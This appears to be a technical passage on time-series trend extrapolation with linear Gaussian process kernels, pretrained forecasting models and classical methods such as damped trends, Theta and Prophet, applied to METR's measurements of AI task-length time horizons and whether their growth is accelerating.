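Saad and colleagues tested AutoGP on all 1,428 M3 monthly series against nine methods, including auto.arima, exponential smoothing, a random walk with drift and two neural networks. AutoGP had the lowest overall error on two measures of point accuracy and one of interval accuracy. The improvements were more than 14% for point forecasts and more than 6% for intervals.

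Saad and colleagues report the lowest error from ten random seeds. This favours AutoGP and the neural networks, whose results vary by chance, over auto.arima, which gives the same forecast every time. AutoGP takes an average of 35 seconds per series, compared with 13 for auto.arima.

The nine rivals did not include the model of Corani and colleagues, and the two sets of results are hard to compare. Corani and colleagues report medians over 1,078 of the series, Saad and colleagues report means over all 1,428, and the two papers use different error measures. The AutoGP comparison also tests whole methods, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the linear kernel.

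### Linear kernels in the training data of pretrained models

Pretrained forecasting models take the idea of learning from other series much further. They are neural networks that train on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further fitting. Several train partly or entirely on artificial series drawn from Gaussian processes whose kernels often include linear ones.

The best-documented case is Chronos, a family of models from Amazon. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, adapted language models to predict the next value of a series in the way that they would predict the next word. About 90% of the training series were mixtures of real ones. The rest came from KernelSynth, a program that generates each series in three steps:

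1. Draw between one and five kernels at random from a fixed list.
2. Combine them by random additions and multiplications.
3. Draw 1,024 values from a Gaussian process with mean zero and the resulting kernel.

The list includes the linear kernel σ² + tt', with σ equal to 0, 1 or 10, so the slope variance is always 1 and the intercept variance is 0, 1 or 100. Three of the 31 settings listed are linear kernels. If each setting is equally likely, about a quarter of the synthetic series involve a linear kernel, which is 2–3% of all the training series. Some of those have no straight-line trend, because multiplying another kernel by a linear one scales that kernel's pattern instead of adding a trend.

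*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes KernelSynth as an inversion of the automatic kernel search by Duvenaud and colleagues, because KernelSynth starts with kernels and produces a series.

Chronos learns by maximising a log-likelihood, which is a proper score, so for series drawn from a known Gaussian process its best possible forecast is the posterior predictive distribution. If every training series came from a linear kernel plus noise, an ideal network would reproduce the forecasts of Bayesian linear regression. With many kernels in the training data, it would average over them according to how well each explains the series so far, though a real network only approximates these ideal forecasts.

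Chronos performed best when about 10% of its training data were synthetic. A version trained only on KernelSynth series did worse than versions that also used real data, but it still beat several established methods on real series. These experiments varied the share of synthetic data but kept the same kernels, so they do not show how much the linear kernel contributes.

Later models use similar generators:

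- *TempoPFN* (2025) trains on synthetic series. Its version of KernelSynth lists no linear kernel, but a second Gaussian process generator includes one.
- *Reverso* (2026) keeps the linear kernel and also gives half of its Gaussian process series a mean function with a linear trend.
- *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) uses about 10 million KernelSynth series and names the linear kernel as the source of trend.
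- *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) draws from 41 kernels, including linear ones, and adds them four times as often as it multiplies them. Half of its series also have a mean function, which may be linear, quadratic or another shape.

Two papers on Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, describe its synthetic data differently. The first technical report, *Chronos-2* (2025), lists two generators for single series, neither of them KernelSynth. The extended paper of the same title, by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), includes KernelSynth among the generators that supply the building blocks for groups of related series, and gives linear and periodic kernels as examples.

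A model whose training data includes series generated from linear kernels can still forecast trends poorly. The original Chronos continued an artificial straight line correctly but had difficulty with exponential growth. It also tended to underestimate a trend when it had too little history. When it was given 120 months of the airline passenger series, its 24-month forecast levelled off, but with 144 months its forecast followed the rise more closely.

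Chronos also cannot forecast values above 15 times the average absolute value of the history it receives. For the five-point series, whose average is 5, this limit is 75, which the least-squares line passes just after time 41.

### Pretrained models against automatic ARIMA

The two comparisons published in October 2026 test pretrained models against ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but neither includes a Gaussian process forecaster. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 100 forecasting tasks, 68 of which involve several related series. Chronos-2's win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a method is more accurate, was about 42 percentage points higher than that of the best statistical method, a combination of several automatic procedures. Part of that lead comes from using information in related series, which a model that forecasts each series separately cannot do.

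*Foundation or Formula?* compares methods on single series. One test uses 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and gives each method either the last 24 observations or the full history. The score is the mean absolute scaled error, which is the mean absolute error divided by the average error of a simple seasonal forecast on the training data.

| Method | Last 24 observations | Full history |
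|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pretrained) | 1.027 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 1.046 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 1.087 | 0.917 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.966 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 0.939 |

The best pretrained model's error is 13% lower than automatic ARIMA's with 24 observations, but only about 2% lower with the full history. The priors of Corani and colleagues also helped most on the shortest series. In both cases, information from other series makes up for a lack of data. However, the pretrained models' training data may have included some of the M4 data, which would make their errors misleadingly low.

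A second test reduces that risk by forecasting 101 US macroeconomic series for January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the differences were not significant. Most of these series have trends. TimesFM-3 fits and removes a straight line from strongly trending series before its network processes them, much as a forecaster might subtract a fitted line before using a Gaussian process. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. They occurred in series where it extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, far beyond what followed.

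In simulations with a longer horizon, pretrained models made the opposite mistake. The series had grown along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 200 before the forecasts began. Over the next 48 steps, the series stayed level, but the average forecast fell to 128 for TimesFM-3 and 146 for Chronos-2. This decline resembles the way forecasts with a squared exponential kernel return to the mean, but the experiment cannot show whether the networks have learned anything similar.

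## When a straight line extrapolates badly

A straight line fitted to those S-shaped series would have erred in the opposite direction, rising after the growth had stopped. A linear kernel assumes a constant slope, and few real series keep one for long. Markets fill up, and a falling price cannot go below zero. The remedies let the slope fade or change, or let the line bend, and each assumes something different about the future slope.

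### Damped trends

Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing, keeps running estimates of a series' level ℓ and slope b, and extends the latest slope indefinitely. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) changed it by multiplying the slope by a damping factor φ, between 0 and 1, at every future step:

forecast h steps ahead = ℓ + (φ + φ² + ... + φʰ)b

With φ = 1 this is Holt's method. A smaller φ damps the trend, so the slope of the forecast shrinks by a constant percentage at each step and the forecast levels off at ℓ + bφ/(1 − φ).

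For the five-point series, we can take the level at the last observation, 8.4, and the slope, 1.7, from the least-squares line. With φ = 0.9, the next three steps add 1.53, 1.38 and 1.24, so the forecast at time 5 is 12.55, compared with 13.50 for the line. At time 20 the forecast is 21.4, compared with 39.0 for the line, and it never passes 23.7.

R's forecast package keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98 by default. These two limits give similar forecasts at time 5 (11.72 and 13.30), but the forecasts eventually level off at 15.2 and 91.7. The value of φ matters most at long horizons, and a short series contains little information about it.

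A Gaussian process can represent the same idea. Suppose the change at each step has mean zero and variance v, and the changes at steps i and j have correlation φ^|i−j|. Adding up the changes gives the kernel

k(t, t') = v Σ φ^|i−j|, summed over i = 1, ..., t and j = 1, ..., t'

If φ = 1, every term equals 1 and the sum is vtt', the linear kernel without an intercept. If φ = 0, only the terms with i = j remain, which gives v min(t, t'), the Brownian kernel of a random walk. A damped trend falls between these two cases. Without measurement noise, its forecasts follow Gardner and McKenzie's formula, with the latest change as the slope at the last observation.

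Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series of the first M competition and found that it improved accuracy, especially at long horizons. The M4 competition later compared the methods on far more series. One of its measures was the symmetric percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | Long-run forecast | M4 error |
|---|---|---|
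| Holt's method | Line with the latest slope | 13.8% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Flat | 13.1% |
| Damped trend | Levels off | 12.7% |
| Theta method | Line with half the fitted slope | 12.3% |

By this measure, extending the full slope was worse than ignoring the trend. On the competition's other measure, the mean absolute scaled error, Holt's method beat the flat forecast, but the damped trend still beat both.

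### The Theta method

Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published the Theta method in 2000. In its standard form, after any seasonal adjustment, it has four steps:

1. Fit a least-squares line to the series.
2. Make a second series by doubling every observation's distance from the line.
3. Forecast the second series by simple exponential smoothing, which gives a flat forecast.
4. Average that forecast with the extended line.

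In the example, the second series is 2.4, 2.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 9.6. Because the series rises at every step, smoothing works best with all the weight on the latest value, which gives a forecast of 9.6. The line reaches 13.5 at time 5, and the average of the two forecasts is 11.55.

Averaging a line with a flat forecast halves the slope. Hyndman and Billah (2003) showed that the whole procedure is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a drift of half the least-squares slope, here 0.85 per step. It therefore belongs to the same ARIMA(0, 1, 1) family as the fitted line and the random walk with drift.

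A linear kernel with a slope variance of 0.1 also gave a slope of 0.85 for these data. With 50 observations, however, that kernel would keep 99.9% of the least-squares slope, while the Theta method would still halve it. The Theta method assumes that future growth will be half of past growth, however accurately the forecaster has estimated past growth.

That crude assumption worked well in the M3 competition, where the Theta method had the lowest average symmetric percentage error, 13.0%, compared with 13.2% for the commercial program ForecastPro and 14.0% for an automatic ARIMA procedure. The forecasts went at most 18 steps ahead, so the result is weak evidence for halving a slope over much longer periods.

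### Prophet and changes of slope

Facebook's Prophet allows the slope to change at particular dates. Its default trend is

f(t) = a + bt + Σ δ_j max(0, t − s_j)

where the slope changes by δ_j at date s_j. The program spaces 25 possible dates evenly over the first 80% of the series. Each δ_j has a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, so the fitted trend uses few of the dates unless the data clearly call for more.

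Suppose the slope of the five-point series can change only at time 0. Without a prior, least squares gives a slope of 1.34 before time 0 and 2.06 after it, which raises the forecast at time 5 from 13.50 to 14.86. But with a noise variance of 1, the change of 0.71 has a standard error of 1.20, so there is little evidence for it. A Laplace prior with a scale of 2 or less sets the change to exactly zero, which restores the straight line.

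Prophet's point forecast extends the last slope, as Holt's method does. For the interval, Prophet simulates future slope changes with the same average frequency and size as those it found in the past. It treats rises and falls in the slope as equally likely, so it assumes the slope has no tendency to fade. If the fit finds almost no past changes, the interval includes almost no future ones. By default, Prophet allows no slope changes in the last 20% of the series, so it can be slow to pick up a recent acceleration.

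If the δ_j have normal priors instead, the trend is a Gaussian process. Each possible change in slope adds v_δ max(0, t − s_j) max(0, t' − s_j) to the linear kernel, where v_δ is the prior variance of the change. Allowing a change at every step gives the integrated random walk.

### Local lines and local curves

Another remedy is to fit a line or curve to recent observations only. Fendick, in *Gaussian Processes for Local Polynomial Forecasting of Time Series*, does this with a Gaussian process for the changes since the start of a short window. For a single series, the kernel is

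k(t, t') = α min(t, t') − βtt'

Let x be the total change over a window of length T. With α and β estimated from the window, the forecast is a straight line from the last observation with slope

x/T − α/x

The first term is the average change and the second shrinks it. In the example, x = 7, T = 4 and α = 0.92, so the slope is 1.75 − 0.13 = 1.62 and the forecast at time 5 is 13.86.

Because the estimate of β is −2.83, the minus sign in the kernel becomes a plus, and the model is the random walk with uncertain drift, with a slope variance of 2.83. The shrinkage factor is 1 − 1/z², the same factor that results from setting the slope variance by maximum likelihood. Here, however, the factor becomes negative if the average change is less than one standard error from zero, and the forecast then turns back towards the start of the window.

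To get a curve, Fendick applies the same step to the series of estimated slopes, which gives the rate at which the slope is changing. Repeating the step gives higher-order terms. In tests on several related series with wave-shaped trends, the method beat least squares by a wide margin when the noise was strongly correlated between the series, but least squares did better overall when there was no noise.

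Extrapolating a local line assumes that the recent slope will last, while extrapolating a local quadratic makes the riskier assumption that the slope will keep changing at its recent rate. A quadratic fitted to the five points forecasts 18.4 at time 5 and 124 at time 20, although the evidence for curvature is slight.

### Constant growth on a logarithmic scale

If a series grows by a constant percentage, its slope rises with its level and no straight line fits it. But its logarithm does follow a straight line, because if y = A exp(bt), then log y = log A + bt, which has slope b. A linear kernel on the logarithms therefore assumes an uncertain but constant growth rate. The doubling time is (log 2)/b, using natural logarithms, and forecasts of y can never fall below zero.

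The logarithms of the five observations have a least-squares slope of 0.370, or growth of about 45% per step. The fitted line reaches 3.33 at time 5, so the forecast is exp(3.33), or about 27.9, more than twice the 13.50 from the line on the original scale. After allowing for the change of scale, the observations are about ten times as probable under the best-fitting growth curve as under the best-fitting straight line. Five points are too few to settle the choice between the curve and the line, but that choice affects the forecast more than any of the other remedies.

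| Method | Time 5 | Time 10 | Time 20 | Assumption about the future slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 13.5 | 22.0 | 39.0 | Constant |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 21.4 | Shrinks by 10% per step |
| Theta method | 11.6 | 15.8 | 24.3 | Half the fitted slope |
| One change of slope, no prior | 14.9 | 25.1 | 45.7 | The latest slope lasts |
| Quadratic | 18.4 | 43.0 | 124 | Keeps rising at a constant rate |
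| Line on a log scale | 27.9 | 178 | 7,191 | Rises in proportion to the level |

An interval that is symmetric on the log scale becomes asymmetric when converted back to the original scale. If we treat the estimated noise variance as exact, the 95% interval at time 5 is 3.33 ± 0.33 on the log scale. Taking exponentials of both ends gives 20.1 to 38.8, which extends 7.8 below the central forecast of 27.9 and 10.9 above it. That forecast is the median of the converted distribution. The mean is higher, at 28.3, because large outcomes lie further from the median than small ones.

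The lopsidedness is mild here because the standard deviation on the log scale is only 0.17. With a standard deviation of 1, the interval would run from a seventh of the median to seven times the median, and the mean would be 65% above the median. Uncertainty about a growth rate quickly produces a standard deviation that large as the forecast horizon lengthens.

### METR's measurements of AI task length

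METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of 228 tasks, mostly in software. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR calls this length the model's "50% time horizon", which is unrelated to a forecast horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

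These task lengths lie close to a straight line when plotted on a log scale against release date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

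The slope depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods when it moved to the current set of tasks in January 2026. The last two columns of the table extrapolate at each growth rate from the 320 minutes measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
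| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle estimate, and the other two estimates fall outside it. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for a change in the rate of progress.

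Even a small shift in the starting date can change the doubling time. METR's estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, but the doubling time measured to Claude Opus 4.5 is 151 days from the March version and 116 days from the November version.

The slope also depends on the tasks. The doubling time from 2023 was 165 days with the previous set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper.

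Errors that affect every model equally do much less harm, because multiplying all the task lengths by a constant moves a line on a log scale up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the slope.

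### Why one linear kernel cannot represent acceleration

Every function drawn from a linear kernel has a constant slope, so on a log scale it has a constant doubling time. A larger slope variance allows steeper lines but does not let the slope increase over time.

Suppose task length doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth. The cumulative number of doublings is then 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The least-squares line rises by 2.5 doublings a year and forecasts 11.5 for the next year. If the acceleration continues, the true value will be 15, so the forecast task length is too low by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11. Further observations would reduce the uncertainty about the average slope, but the model would still treat the bend as noise.

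Adding another kernel lets the model follow the bend, but the choice of kernel then decides what happens next:

- A squared exponential kernel treats the recent speed-up as a temporary departure, so the forecast returns to the long-run line.
- A Brownian kernel makes the ground already gained permanent, but future growth returns to the average rate.
- A quadratic term makes the acceleration continue at the same rate.

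People who study these data disagree along similar lines. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will be temporary and will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which he described in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* as somewhat but not much faster progress.

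Others expect further acceleration. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) accepts the argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite task length, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. METR adds that there is little data on how strong this effect will be, even though one prominent forecasting model is highly sensitive to it.

There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's research with unusually deep access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the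 acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the finding concerns a broader index of capabilities than task length. Still, it suggests that the slope could change for a reason that a line fitted to earlier models cannot take into account.

### Noisy measurements at the end of the series

The latest observations have the most influence on whether a trend seems to bend, and in METR's data they are also the least precise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already measured at about 12 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at any of the three growth rates in the table would have given 7 to 10 hours.

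The apparent acceleration is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is lopsided even on a log scale: its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end. For Opus 4.5, the interval is 2.8 to 12.2 hours, and the corresponding factors are 2.3 and 1.9. Few of the tasks are long enough for the best models to fail, so it is hard to tell a strong model from a very strong one.

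A Gaussian process can give each observation its own noise variance by replacing σ²I with a diagonal matrix of different values. This reduces the influence of the latest points but still treats their errors as symmetric and independent. METR's errors are not independent, because every model attempts mostly the same tasks.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends lines fitted from 2019 and from 2023, leaves out models measured above that limit. This avoids the least reliable measurements, but dropping observations because they are high tends to flatten the slope. Recording such a model only as "above 16 hours" would keep some of the information, though the exact Gaussian process formulas would no longer apply. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty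 and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Bayesian analyses of the METR data

The most direct test of the trend's shape is a Bayesian analysis by Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss fitted an item response model, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. All four fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when task length passes 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the linear trend, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic one.

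With normal priors on the coefficients, the linear version puts a linear kernel on ability, and the quadratic version adds a t² term. The two intervals barely overlap, so each is much too narrow for a forecaster who does not know which shape is right. Averaging over the shapes would give a wider, more realistic interval, but because the data do not favour any of them, the weights would come almost entirely from the prior.

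Other statistical work mostly concerns the individual task lengths. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a second Bayesian version. For recent leading models, its estimate of the task length at an 80% chance of success was about twice METR's. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested an increase of about 20% in the 80% figures and judged Bayesian models relatively unlikely to move the results outside the existing intervals.

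Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use a smooth curve instead of a straight line to relate the logarithm of human time to a task's difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the log scale are therefore not equal gains in ability, and part of any bend in the trend may come from how the tasks' difficulty varies with human time.

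Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the published estimates, but they see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship continues beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. No published analysis seems to have fitted these data with a Gaussian process that has both a linear kernel and a kernel for permanent changes of slope. Such a Gaussian process would widen the interval to allow for acceleration or slowdown, but the data include so few leading models that the estimated size of the slope changes would depend heavily on its prior.
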